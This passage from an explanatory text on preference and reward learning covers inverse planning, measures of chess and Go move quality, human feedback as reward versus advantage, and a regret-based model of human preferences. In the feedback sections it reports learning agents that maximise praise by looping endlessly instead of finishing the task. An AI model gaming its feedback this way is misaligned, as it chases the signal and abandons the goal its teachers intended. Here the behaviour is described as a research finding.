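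People also improve with practice, but most methods that allow for human error assume that a person keeps making the same kinds of error. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) identifies this as a gap and infers preferences from someone who is still learning, without assuming that the person is already close to optimal.

### How people read a path

In *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested whether ordinary people infer goals in a similar way. Their participants were observers, so the results concern how people explain actions, not how they choose their own.

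In the first experiment, 16 people watched 99 short animations of an "alien" moving around a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high. The grid contained three possible goals, marked A, B and C, and a wall that sometimes had a gap in it. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. In the model, each straight step carries the same penalty whatever the goal, so the rewards collected so far contain no information about where the alien is going. The observer has to judge how efficient each step would be for each goal.

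The most informative results came from the wall with a gap. When the wall was solid, an alien that walked around it could have been heading for either A or B, and people rated the two about equally likely. When a gap offered a shorter way to B, people who saw the same path rated A nearly twice as likely, so they were taking into account a better action that the alien had passed up.

Baker and colleagues compared the ratings with four models. Three assumed that the alien follows the logistic rule on expected value, with one fixed goal, a goal that can change, or a possible stop along the way. The fourth was a rule of thumb that used only the last move.

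| | Correlation, first experiment | Correlation, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Possible stop along the way | 0.93 | 0.58 |
| Last move only | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The rule of thumb did almost as well as the best model because, on most paths, the last move pointed to the same goal as the whole path. It failed mainly in the trials with a gap, where the earlier detour made the goal clear but the last move was ambiguous.

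In the second experiment, another 16 people saw the path up to its latest pause and then judged which goal the alien had at an earlier point. Models that did not allow the goal to change did poorly because they had to give the same answer for every point on a path. The best model also assumed four times as much noise as in the first experiment. Baker and colleagues suggest that the task was harder, and the instructions had told participants that scientists were unsure how the aliens decide where to go.

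## Measuring human moves against the best move in chess and Go

Chess and Go offer better evidence than Rust had on Harold Zurcher. Rust had no maintenance bills to check, so he had to infer what Zurcher expected a worn engine to cost. In chess and Go, programs now play far better than any person and can estimate the value of every move a player could have made. An observer can therefore calculate how much each human move lost and test whether these losses explain what people play.

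### What a bad move costs

In one simple chess endgame, White has a king on e6 and a pawn on e5, Black has only a king on e8, and it is White's turn. White has four legal moves, all with the king. Moving to d6 or f6 wins, because the king can then escort the pawn to the far end of the board, where it becomes a queen. Moving back to d5 or f5 lets the black king get in front of the pawn, which leads to a draw if both sides play perfectly.

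If a win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0, V* is 1. Q* is 1 for the two winning moves and 0.5 for the two retreats, so a retreat has an optimal advantage of −0.5.

In most chess positions, nobody can work out the result of perfect play, so a chess program, or engine, searches some way ahead and scores each position in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). The centipawn loss of a move is the score after the engine's best move minus the score after the move played. If White's score is 600 after the best move and 0 after a retreat, the retreat has a centipawn loss of 600.

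The same centipawn loss can be a disaster in one position and trivial in another. The chess website Lichess therefore converts centipawns into a chance of winning, using results from games between players rated 2300:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.00368 × centipawns))

A fall from 0 to −300 cuts the chance of winning from 50% to 25%, but a fall from 1,200 to 900 cuts it only from 99% to 96%. In the endgame above, a retreat cuts the chance of winning from 90% to 50%, which is close to the true loss of half a point.

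Both measures estimate the negated optimal advantage. With perfect play, every position is a win, a draw or a loss, so a move can lower the position's true value by only 0, 0.5 or 1. A move that loses 20 centipawns may not change the true result. The finer gradations reflect the engine's uncertainty and, for winning chances, how often real players make mistakes later.

### Rating players by their moves

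Most amateur chess players have Elo ratings between 1000 and 2000, and grandmasters are typically above 2500. Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, looked for a way to measure skill from the moves alone instead of the results of games. They had an engine evaluate the available moves in each position, and gave each move a weight:

y = exp(−(δ/s)^c)

Here δ is the move's loss in pawns, scaled to compress large losses because a two-pawn mistake may be as fatal as a five-pawn one. The sensitivity parameter s is lower for players who notice smaller differences between moves. The consistency parameter c is higher for players who avoid large mistakes more reliably.

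The best move has a weight of 1 and a probability of p₀. A move with weight y has a probability of p₀ raised to the power 1/y, and p₀ is set so that the probabilities add up to 1. Regan and Haworth found that this fitted better than dividing each weight by the total. With c = 1, dividing by the total would make the model the logistic rule applied to δ.

Suppose the game is level and a player has three moves, which lose 0, 20 and 100 centipawns. With the parameters that Regan and Haworth estimated, the model gives these probabilities:

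| | Loses 0 | Loses 20 | Loses 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player rated 2700 | 74% | 25% | 0.2% |
| Player rated 1600 | 65% | 29% | 6% |

The two players choose the best move at fairly similar rates. The larger difference is in how often they make the serious mistake.

The estimates come from tournament games between players rated near 1600, 1700 and so on up to 2700. Sensitivity tracked rating closely. The estimate of s rose from 0.080 at 2700 to 0.168 at 1600, and the only groups out of order were those rated 1800 and 1900, whose estimates were almost equal. Players rated 2700 chose the engine's first move 56% of the time, and players rated 1600 chose it 43% of the time. The model predicted 56% and 44%. Players with the same rating had nearly the same estimates in the 1970s as in the 2000s, which is evidence against the common belief that ratings have inflated.

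Regan and Haworth fitted only averages for groups and had not yet worked out confidence intervals, so their study does not establish how accurately the method would rate one person. Their model also treats each move as independent of the one before, although they acknowledge that real players often follow a plan.

Another limitation is that the model always gives the engine's best move the highest probability. The blog post *predicting chess and horses* (2019) explains that a beginner might have only a 25% chance of playing that move, but no other move can have a higher chance. The model therefore can't describe a trap that most beginners fall into.

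### Exact errors in the endgame

Engine scores are an awkward way to identify errors, because an engine may score one move higher than another when both lead to the same result. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) avoids this problem by using tablebases, which list the exact result of every position with only a few pieces. Programmers compute these tables by working backwards from positions where the game is over.

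Anderson and colleagues studied chess positions with at most six pieces, including the kings and pawns. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. A blunder is therefore any move whose exact optimal advantage is negative. Their data contained 24.6 million decisions by amateurs playing online and 880,000 by the world's strongest players in tournaments.

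They measured the difficulty of a position by the fraction of its legal moves that are blunders. In the endgame with the white pawn, two of the four legal moves are blunders, so the difficulty is 0.5. A simple formula described the error rates quite well. It assumes that a player is c times as likely to choose any particular sound move as any particular blunder, with c about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the top players. (This c is unrelated to the consistency parameter.) For the pawn endgame, the formula predicts that amateurs will blunder about 6% of the time and top players about 1%.

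The difficulty of the position predicted blunders much better than the player's skill or the time left on the clock. A model that used only features of the position was right 75% of the time, in a sample where half the decisions were blunders and guessing would be right 50% of the time. Using only the players' ratings gave 55%, and using only the time left gave 53%. Adding ratings and time to the features of the position did not improve the prediction.

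Skill still matters. Even someone who moved at random would blunder more often in positions with more blunders available. When Anderson and colleagues held the exact position fixed, ratings predicted blunders with 62% accuracy, against 54% for time. But one bad move is weak evidence about the player, because it may mainly reflect the position.

In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. A model in which skill is only greater sensitivity to loss would predict the opposite. In the examples that Anderson and colleagues give, the player had a forced win and could not do worse than draw, so giving up the win could not have been a sacrifice for a larger advantage later. Stronger players may share a rule of thumb that fails in these positions, but the study does not establish the cause.

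### Go decisions before and after AlphaGo

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, defeated the former world champion Lee Sedol at Go. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined whether professionals played better afterwards. The study used KataGo, another superhuman program, to evaluate more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game.

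The Decision Quality Index is 100 minus the difference, in percentage points, between the win rate of KataGo's move and that of the player's move. If KataGo's move would win 55% of the time and the player's 52%, the index is 97. The 3-point difference is an estimate of the move's regret.

Decision quality changed comparatively little for 66 years and then rose sharply. Shin and colleagues also identified the first move in each game that created a sequence not seen earlier in their records. After superhuman programs arrived, these novel moves improved by about 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, adjusted for the player and the move number. Novel moves had previously scored 0.61 points lower than other moves, and this gap shrank to 0.09.

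An improvement of 0.60 percentage points is small for one move, but each player makes about 30 of the first 60 moves, so the player's segment regret over the opening falls by about 18 percentage points.

Memorising the programs' moves is unlikely to explain all of the players' improvement. When Shin and colleagues removed the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining moves still improved. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although almost every game has reached a new position by then, and so did replies to opponents who had just departed from KataGo's recommendations. It is harder to prove that the programs caused the improvement, since the study compares periods and other things may have changed at the same time. The study also scores moves with a program of the same general kind as those the players learned from, so a shift towards its style would raise the index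 even if that style made little difference against human opponents.

### Predicting what people play

The main objection to these measures is that they assume perfect play after the move, and people don't play perfectly. Suppose one move wins only if the player then finds a long series of exact moves, which this player would do 40% of the time and otherwise lose. Another move leads to a safe draw. The safe move has an optimal advantage of −0.5, yet it is worth 0.5 to this player, while the winning move is worth only 0.4. A player may also choose between two drawing moves based on which will give a human opponent more trouble. Exact loss can't explain this choice because neither move loses anything against perfect play.

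If people's choices closely followed engine values, engines should predict human moves well. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, compared engines with Maia, a family of neural networks trained on millions of online games to predict the next move. Each network learned from players of one skill level. Versions of Stockfish, a leading engine, matched 33% to 41% of human moves. Leela, an engine modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, matched 46%, and Maia almost 53%.

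Among versions of Stockfish, the strongest were the best at predicting the moves of players at almost every level, including weak ones, so weakening the engine did not make it play more like a human. Letting Maia search ahead made its predictions 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate. Maia was better than Leela at predicting large mistakes.

Regan and Haworth's model gives every move a probability, but its most probable move is always the engine's best move. The model therefore cannot pick the move played more often than its engine does, so on this measure it is fair to compare Maia with an engine that gives only a single move.

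Later networks widened the gap. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate networks with one that adjusts to the players' ratings, and *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) extended it to individual players. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduced Maia-3 and compared several networks on the same 884,049 positions. The original Maia predicted 51.6% of moves, Maia-2 52.0%, Allie 55.9% and Maia-3 57.1%. No model could get close to 100%, because the same player may choose differently in the same position. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticises the usual practice of counting only correct predictions because it ignores how much people's choices vary.

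Maia-3 predicted human moves substantially better when it was given the previous seven positions as well as the current one. Earlier positions have almost no effect on which move is best now, but people may continue a plan they began earlier. A score based only on the current position does not account for this.

The clock also affects people's choices, though it doesn't change the value of a move under perfect play. Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, found that the average human loss rose from 60 centipawns when players had plenty of time to 136 when less than 5% of their time remained. They trained two similar networks, only one of which had the clock as an input. In severe time trouble, the average loss of the network without the clock was about 15 centipawns below the human average, while the other network's was within 1.4 centipawns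 of it. Here centipawn loss is useful for checking whether a model's mistakes are as large as people's, even though it would predict the moves themselves poorly.

Under the soft model in the previous section, Maia's predictions can be read as estimates of how good the moves look to players. The results count against using an engine's values in place of the players' own, but they do not show that people ignore how good a move is.

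The two should be closer for people who can calculate more accurately, and Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, found evidence of this. Carlson added engine evaluations, including the centipawn loss of each likely move, to Maia-3's predictions. The resulting model had a lower prediction loss than the same model trained without the evaluations, by 2.3% for players with online ratings of 2800 to 2900 and by 9.6% for those above 3000. The benefit was largest where the move Maia-3 predicted as most likely was a tactical mistake that the player avoided.

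In Go, a similar addition reduced the loss by about 2% for professionals and made almost no difference for strong amateurs. It helped about as much with professional games from 2014 and 2015 as with games from 2025, so the professionals were probably not just repeating moves they had learned from programs. The chess results are less informative about weaker players, because Carlson had no engine scores for most of the games below 2800.

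## Explaining praise and criticism from human teachers

Centipawn loss cannot express praise, because the best possible move scores zero and every other move scores worse. But human teachers praise as well as criticize. They say "good dog" to a puppy that walks to the door and "bad dog" to one that digs up the flowers. Some computer programs learn from the same kind of feedback, and they need an assumption about what it means.

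Teachers might give feedback as a reward, like a biscuit, and expect the learner to collect as much of it as possible. Or they might use feedback to comment on the action the learner has just taken, comparing it with either the behaviour they want to teach or the learner's usual behaviour. If they compare it with the learner's usual behaviour, the feedback resembles the advantage under the learner's current policy, which is positive for any action that is better than what the learner usually does.

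These readings predict different feedback as the learner improves. Suppose a dog can reach the house through the flowerbeds, by a detour or by the direct path, and that these routes are worth −10, −6 and −4 to its owner. If feedback is a reward, or compares the route with the one the owner wants, the detour should get the same response throughout training. If the owner compares the route with the dog's habits, the detour scores +4 while the dog usually tramples the flowers, 0 once the detour is a habit, and −2 once the dog usually takes the direct path. Praise for the direct path should fade from 6 to 0 as the dog learns to take it every time.

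### Predicting the teacher's response

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). A TAMER program learns to predict the teacher's feedback for each action in each state, and takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. It doesn't add up the feedback it might receive later. Knox and Stone argue that this is unnecessary because an attentive teacher considers an action's long-term effects before responding to it.

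After each response from the teacher, the program compares it with its prediction and corrects part of the error. If the teacher does nothing, the program makes no correction, since the teacher may have looked away or finished. When actions follow each other quickly, the program has to estimate which one the teacher meant. In one task, a simulated car acted about every 150 milliseconds, and the program divided each response among the actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier.

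Nine people trained TAMER programs to play Tetris. By the third game, the programs cleared an average of 66 lines. Most programs that learned without a teacher had barely begun to improve by then, although the best of them eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines.

The survey *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) interprets TAMER's feedback as the action value under the policy the teacher has in mind. Action value and advantage rank the actions in any one state identically, so TAMER would choose the same action from either kind of feedback, as long as the teacher's standard stayed the same. Knox and Stone already suspected that people expect more from a learner as it improves, but they had not tested this.

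### Circling for praise

Treating feedback as a reward can fail badly. For example, suppose a dog walks from the gate to the path and then to the porch. From the porch it can enter the house, which ends the walk, or run back to the gate across a flowerbed. Its owner responds as follows.

| Step | Feedback |
|---|---|
| Gate to path | +1 |
| Path to porch | +1 |
| Porch to house | +2 |
| Porch to gate, across the flowerbed | −1 |

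A dog that walks straight in collects 4. But each lap of the gate, path and porch adds 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so a dog that maximizes total praise should never go inside. Only heavy discounting prevents this. With γ = 0.9, circling forever from the porch is worth (−1 + 0.9 + 0.81)/(1 − 0.729), or about 2.6, which is more than the 2 for going in. With γ = 0.8, circling is worth only 0.9. TAMER in effect uses γ = 0, so a dog trained with it compares 2 with −1 and goes inside.

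Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call these loops "positive circuits" and show that they are common. In data from earlier experiments, 45 of 46 trainers had given more praise than criticism, and the other had given equal amounts. They had a program maximise the total feedback, without discounting, predicted for each of 19 people who had trained the simulated car to climb a hill. In all 19 cases the car ended up never reaching the top. In a new experiment, people taught a simulated robot to cross a grid. The robots did worse the more weight they gave to future feedback, and 86.6% of the trainers created a positive circuit.

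Knox and Stone also avoided the problem by making the task continue after the goal. If the owner always carries the dog from the house back to the gate, going in earns 4 every three steps and circling earns only 1. In this version, robots with a discount factor of 0.99 learned the task well. Engineers can therefore get good behaviour by treating feedback as a reward, whether or not teachers mean it as one.

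An owner whose feedback matched the advantage would teach the dog something different. Suppose each step has a reward of −1 and the dog now enters the house half the time when it reaches the porch, so it needs four more steps from there on average. Going in takes only one step, so its advantage is +3. Running back to the gate raises the average to seven steps, so its advantage is −3. The other two steps of the lap have an advantage of 0 because the dog has no alternative to them. The feedback for a lap then totals −3, so the dog gains nothing by circling.

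Under any policy, without chance or discounting, the state values cancel around a loop, as they did in the telescoping identity, so the advantages add up to the rewards in the loop. If every step has a negative reward, feedback that exactly matched the advantage under one policy could never produce a praise loop.

### The same behaviour after different histories

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether teachers take the learner's habits into account. They asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without crossing green ones. Each person learned that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them by a roundabout route, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route.

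The dog walked to the goal three times. It behaved as described on the first two walks, and on the third it always took the roundabout route. After every step, people responded by moving a slider between −50 (a mild electric shock) and 50 (praise and treats). MacGlashan and colleagues compared the responses to the first step of the third walk, since that step was identical for everyone. The second column below repeats the predictions for the detour in the opening example.

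| Dog's earlier behaviour | Advantage of the detour in the example | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +4 | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | 0 | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −2 | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the step if the dog had previously behaved badly and to criticise it otherwise. Neither a fixed reward for each action nor a comparison with a fixed target can explain this. Fatigue is an unlikely cause because everyone had watched the same number of walks.

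The middle row fits the advantage less well. A dog that repeats its usual detour has done no better or worse than before, so it should get neither praise nor criticism, but people clearly criticised it. They may have been comparing the dog with a standard somewhere between its habits and the best route. They may also have been annoyed that it had ignored their feedback from two walks. The experiment is stronger evidence that feedback depends on the learner's policy than that it equals the advantage.

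### Learning from feedback as advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues built this idea into an algorithm called COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. Unlike TAMER, COACH does not predict feedback. It uses each response to adjust the policy directly:

change in θ = α × f × ∇π(a|s) / π(a|s)

Here θ (theta) stands for the adjustable numbers that determine the policy, α (alpha) sets the size of each adjustment, and f is the feedback. π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and ∇π(a|s) is how fast that probability changes as each number in θ increases.

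A single number, θ, is enough to describe the dog's choice on the porch. Let its chance of going in be 1/(1 + exp(−θ)), which is 50% when θ is 0, and let α be 1. If the dog goes in and hears +2, θ rises from 0 to 1 and the chance of going in rises to 73%. If it runs across the flowerbed and hears −1, θ rises from 0 to 0.5 and the chance rises to 62%, so the dog learns to go in either way. Praise at the gate and on the path cannot make circling attractive, because under this rule, praise for one step never counts towards the value of another.

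The rule comes from a standard result about the policy gradient, the direction in which small changes to a policy raise its expected return fastest. If f equals the advantage on average, the adjustments follow this gradient until no small change would raise the expected return. Adding an amount to f that depends only on the state does not change the average adjustment, so f could also equal the action value. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant called E-COACH also converges when feedback equals the advantage.

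A teacher would have to know the learner's policy to give exactly this feedback. Teachers can only estimate it from what they see, and their feedback may be crude. In the version of COACH described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), f is −1, 0 or 1, so it gives the direction of each adjustment but not the size of the advantage.

COACH learned all five behaviours that MacGlashan and colleagues tried to teach a small wheeled robot, each in under two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but tended to forget earlier lessons. In one demonstration with TAMER, the trainer first praised the robot many times in quick succession for staying still near a ball. When the trainer later praised it only once for staying still, it drove off. The single reward was much smaller than TAMER had predicted, so the predicted reward for staying still fell below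 that for moving. Under COACH, any praise for an action makes that action more likely. The comparison favours COACH somewhat, because the only trainer was one of its inventors, who deliberately reduced praise as the robot improved.

### Teaching as communication

Two papers examined what kind of learner people have in mind when they teach. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) reported two experiments. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) reanalysed them and added several more. The figures here are from the later paper.

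In the first experiment, 39 people helped train 24 virtual dogs to follow a path to a house and stay out of the garden. Each dog took one step on a grid of nine squares, and together the dogs covered every possible step. People rated each step on a scale from −1 (a shock) to +1 (treats). One six-step loop followed the path and returned through the garden. The average feedback for each of its steps added up to a total of +1.20, so a dog that wanted treats would have kept circling.

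People might have created such loops because they thought dogs ignore the future or hate scolding more than they like praise. To check, Ho and colleagues asked whether a dog would accept various mixtures of the two. Of 39 people, 35 thought a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all. Given these answers, 36 of the 39 had created at least one loop that a dog would want to repeat. The results were much the same with 80 new people, whether the scale offered only physical treatment, such as shocks and biscuits, or only words.

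The teachers used feedback in different ways. One group of 15 praised correct steps and criticised wrong ones. Another 16 praised almost any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house. Ho and colleagues suggest that the second group may have been teaching the dogs to stay on the path before teaching them where to go.

In the next experiments, each person taught a single dog that improved on a fixed schedule, whatever feedback it received. One group of 37 people saw the dog walk the six-step loop after two perfect days and gave it an average total of +0.67. Another 41 people saw seven perfect days first and gave the loop an average total of +0.19, which was not reliably different from zero. Their praise for the correct steps before the last one fell from about 0.9 on the second day of training to 0.43 on the twelfth, when the dog walked the loop. The advantage reading predicts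 such a decline, but it also predicts that praise for a step the dog always takes will disappear.

Finally, 540 people taught programs that learned from their feedback. Some programs tried to maximise feedback, while others treated it as evidence about which actions the teacher considered correct. All of them learned to stay on the path, but people were much better at getting the second kind to finish the task. The programs that maximised feedback often went in circles to collect praise, and their teachers did not respond by praising the intermediate steps less. The pattern was similar when the learner appeared as a four-year-old boy instead of a dog.

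These results are strong evidence that people do not mean praise as a reward to be maximised, but weaker evidence that they mean it as an advantage. Exact advantages would rule out the loops that people created, at least if wasted steps and trips through the garden have negative rewards. A teacher who usually gets the sign of the advantage right, but not its size, could still create them.

### Encouragement, fatigue and intent

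Teachers also praise to encourage. Advantages average zero under any policy, so a teacher who followed them would give equal amounts of praise and criticism to a learner that isn't improving. Eight of the Tetris trainers in Knox and Stone's 2014 analysis had programs that could not clear ten lines a game, yet all eight gave more praise than criticism. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) examines how this bias toward praise relates to a robot's appearance. If people praise an appealing robot more for the same action, their feedback reflects something that neither reading includes.

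Teachers also give less feedback as training goes on, possibly because of fatigue rather than rising standards. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an earlier test in which a TAMER program was designed to behave worse whenever its trainer's feedback slowed. The trainers responded with more feedback, so they had not simply become too tired to give it. But the program's performance suffered.

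Learners consider what the teacher meant. Ho and colleagues describe experiments by Wulf-Uwe Meyer and others on the "praise/criticism paradox". When people believed that a teacher knew their ability, they took praise as a bad sign and criticism as a good one. This makes sense if feedback is relative to expectations, since praise for an easy success implies that the teacher expected little. People seem to think about punishment similarly. Experiments in *Punishment is organized around principles of communicative inference* found that people expect harmless punishment that communicates something to be as effective as harmful punishment.

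Feedback that matched the advantage under the learner's current policy would still not be the optimal advantage. On the porch, the optimal advantage is 0 for going in and −3 for running back, so a teacher who used the best action as the standard would criticise the dog for running back but never praise it for going in. To infer a teacher's goal from praise, an observer therefore needs to know how the learner was behaving at the time. For example, an owner who praises a detour may want the dog to take detours, or may just prefer them to its earlier habit of walking through the flowers.

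## A model of human preferences based on regret

Someone who compares two film clips of a robot may never have seen it before, so its habits can't be the standard of comparison. The best available action can be. In 2022, Knox and colleagues proposed that people tend to prefer the segment whose decisions fell less far short of the best ones. Their model keeps the logistic rule but uses negated segment regret as the score:

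P(σ₁ over σ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(regret(σ₁) − regret(σ₂)))

In the corridor, the walker who approached the goal has a regret of 0 and the other has a regret of 4, so the model predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first walker. The partial return model predicts 50%.

A step away from the goal adds 2 to a walker's regret in any cell, so the prediction is still 98% if the first walker starts at cell 50 and the second at cell 3. The second walker ends much nearer the goal, at cell 5 instead of cell 48, but its better starting position doesn't reduce its regret.

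If chance plays no part, the two models make identical predictions for complete runs from the same starting state. If the segments share only their starting state, the value of that state still cancels out of the comparison, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out. Without chance, the regret model then compares each segment's partial return plus the best return achievable from its last state. Segments that begin in the same state can therefore show whether people care where a segment leads, but not whether they allow for where it began.

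### What the model assumes about people

Both models give each segment a single score and apply the logistic rule to the difference, so neither can fit a cycle in which most people prefer segment A to B, B to C and C to A. Regret theory predicts such cycles, but the regret model does not, because it compares each segment with the best decisions available in it, not with the other segment. Even if the scores are right, the logistic form could be wrong, for example if people keep making mistakes however large the difference in scores is.

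Both models also score a clip by adding up a value for each step. Two mistakes that each lower the score by 2 count the same as one that lowers it by 4, and without discounting their order does not matter. This assumption would fail if people judged a clip mainly by its worst moment or its ending.

Under the partial return model, a person only has to recognise the rewards in a segment. The regret model assumes that people can also tell good decisions from bad ones, which requires some idea of how well the best decisions would have turned out. Knox and colleagues expect this assumption to hold less well for people with less expertise. For example, a beginner who watches a grandmaster sacrifice a queen may see only a blunder. If people consistently preferred segments that followed an inferior plan, that would count against the assumption, although the cause could be a false belief about the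 task.

Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, object that in a complicated task the regret model would require a person to understand everything about how the task responds to actions. Their own model only requires the person to extrapolate. It adds the segment's rewards to an estimate of the rewards the learner would get afterwards if it kept acting the same way.

In *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) object to measuring regret by optimal advantage because it assumes perfect play after each action. They instead subtract the action's value under the learner's own policy from V*. When the dizzy walker steps from cell 5 towards the goal, the optimal advantage is 0, since that is the right step. But this walker needs nine steps on average to finish, counting that one, and a perfect walker needs five. The step therefore has a regret of 4 under their definition,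 setting aside a bonus for randomness that they include.

The regret model also assumes that people judge decisions and disregard luck, whereas partial return counts luck in full. One clip might show someone winning the lottery from the earlier example, and another someone declining to buy a ticket. Their regrets are 0.9 and 0, so the regret model predicts that 71% of people will prefer the clip without the win. Their partial returns are 99 and 0, so the partial-return model predicts that almost everyone will prefer the win. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, and that their training and how the question is asked can influence which they choose. For people who judge by results, the change in expected return seems a better score.

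Even people who judge decisions may not judge them by their average outcome. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) reports simulations in which some artificial teachers compared risky options as prospect theory describes. A learner that assumed these teachers maximised expected utility chose worse actions than one that allowed for their attitude to risk, probably because the first learner's reward estimates were distorted to fit that attitude.

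### Why zero-regret segments reveal the best actions

Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model is identifiable, meaning that unlimited preferences generated by it determine which policies are optimal. The theorem requires only that people choose the segment with lower regret more than half the time, and choose each segment equally often when the regrets are equal. It therefore holds without the logistic rule, and it covers people who never make mistakes.

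The proof goes as follows:

1. With unlimited data on every pair of segments, the best-fitting reward function has to reproduce the true probability of each preference.
2. These probabilities rank all the segments by regret, so the fitted reward function and the true one produce the same ranking.
3. Regret is never below zero, and a segment made up entirely of best actions has a regret of exactly zero. The segments tied at the top of the ranking are therefore the ones that contain no mistakes.
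4. An action is a best action in some state if and only if it appears there in one of these top segments. The observer can therefore list every best action in every state.
5. A policy is optimal if it uses only actions on this list. Since both reward functions give the same list, they have the same optimal policies.

In the corridor, for example, all one-step segments towards the goal are equally preferred, and each is preferred to any step away from it. The observer learns the right direction in each cell without knowing the size of the penalty.

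Comparisons can reveal ties, because people split evenly between two equally good actions. A demonstration usually shows only one way of doing a task, so an observer can't tell whether an action the person never took would have been just as good.

The argument does not work for partial return. Ranking segments by partial return puts those with the highest rewards at the top, and bad decisions can produce high rewards within a segment.

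### Where partial return fails

Knox and colleagues describe three situations in which even unlimited preferences based on partial return may not reveal the best policies.

One case is when people make no mistakes. In the earlier choice between a sure 0 and an equal chance of winning a prize or losing 10, gambling is better if the prize is 11, and taking the sure 0 is better if it is 9. The preferences between the three possible segments are as follows.

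| | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Prize of 11 | Win, then safe, then lose | Win and lose tie, then safe |
| Prize of 9 | Win, then safe, then lose | Safe, then win and lose tie |

Partial return only ranks the outcomes, but a choice between a gamble and a sure thing depends on how far apart the outcomes are.

The problem can also arise without chance. Suppose a hiker can reach a hut by one steep scramble with a reward of −10 or by a path with two stages. If each stage has a reward of −4, the path totals −8 and is better than the scramble. If each stage has a reward of −6, the path totals −12 and is worse. A person who compares single steps by partial return prefers either stage of the path to the scramble in both cases. Under the regret model, the person prefers the first stage of the path when the path is better and the scramble when the path is worse.

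Mistakes can supply the missing information. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show that under the logistic rule, the frequency of mistakes reveals the size of the gaps between partial returns. About one person in 60,000 would prefer the safe segment to the win if the prize is 11, and about one in 8,000 if it is 9. An observer would need a huge number of comparisons to detect this difference, and Skalse and colleagues warn that the result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. Under the regret model, 62% of people would prefer the gamble to playing safe if the prize is 11, and 38% if it is 9, so a few hundred comparisons would be enough.

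Partial return can also fail when behaviour affects how long a task lasts. In the first section's example, adding 2 to every reward in the corridor makes it best to avoid the goal, but doesn't change the preferences that partial return predicts between equally long segments. It does change the preferences that regret predicts. With the original rewards and a discount factor of 0.99, which keeps the values finite, the regret model predicts that 98% of people will prefer the walker who approaches the goal. With 2 added, it predicts 50%, because both walkers can still walk forever and so neither has made a mistake.

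Knox and colleagues suggest a partial remedy: include segments that end early and fix the reward after the end at 0. Suppose one walker steps from cell 1 into the goal and then rests for a step, while another takes two steps elsewhere in the corridor. Without discounting, their partial returns are −1 and −2, so 73% of people should prefer the walker who finishes. If 2 is added to the reward for each step before the end, the returns are 1 and 2, and only 27% should. The remedy assumes that people consider the time after the end to be worth nothing. That may be wrong if, for instance, a robot that finishes early can do other useful work.

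The remaining failure is that, under partial return, preferences between one-step segments reveal nothing about the discount factor, because discounting affects only later rewards. Suppose a person can take 1 now, or wait one step and then take 2. Waiting is better with a discount factor of 0.9, which makes it worth 1.8, but worse with a factor of 0.4, which makes it worth 0.8. Under partial return, the person prefers the step that takes 2 to the step that takes 1, and prefers either to the step spent waiting, whatever the discount factor. Under the regret model, the person prefers waiting to taking 1 if the factor is 0.9, and taking 1 to waiting if it is 0.4. Knox and colleagues note that the best-known projects that trained language models on human preferences used one-step segments. An observer who already knows the discount factor does not have this problem.

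### What the theorem does not guarantee

The theorem requires every possible pair of segments to appear infinitely often. No real dataset comes close, since Knox and colleagues counted nearly 30 million pairs of three-step segments in a single ten-by-ten grid. The theorem also requires that the observer know how actions change the state, which is necessary to calculate regret, and that people's preferences follow the exact regrets.

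Even then, the theorem guarantees only the set of optimal policies, not the reward function. If people follow the logistic rule exactly, the observer can also recover the size of every mistake, because the log odds between a segment and one with zero regret equal the segment's regret. But Skalse and colleagues prove that choice probabilities based on optimal advantage are unaffected by potential-based shaping of the rewards or by any change that leaves each action's average reward the same, so the observer cannot detect either.

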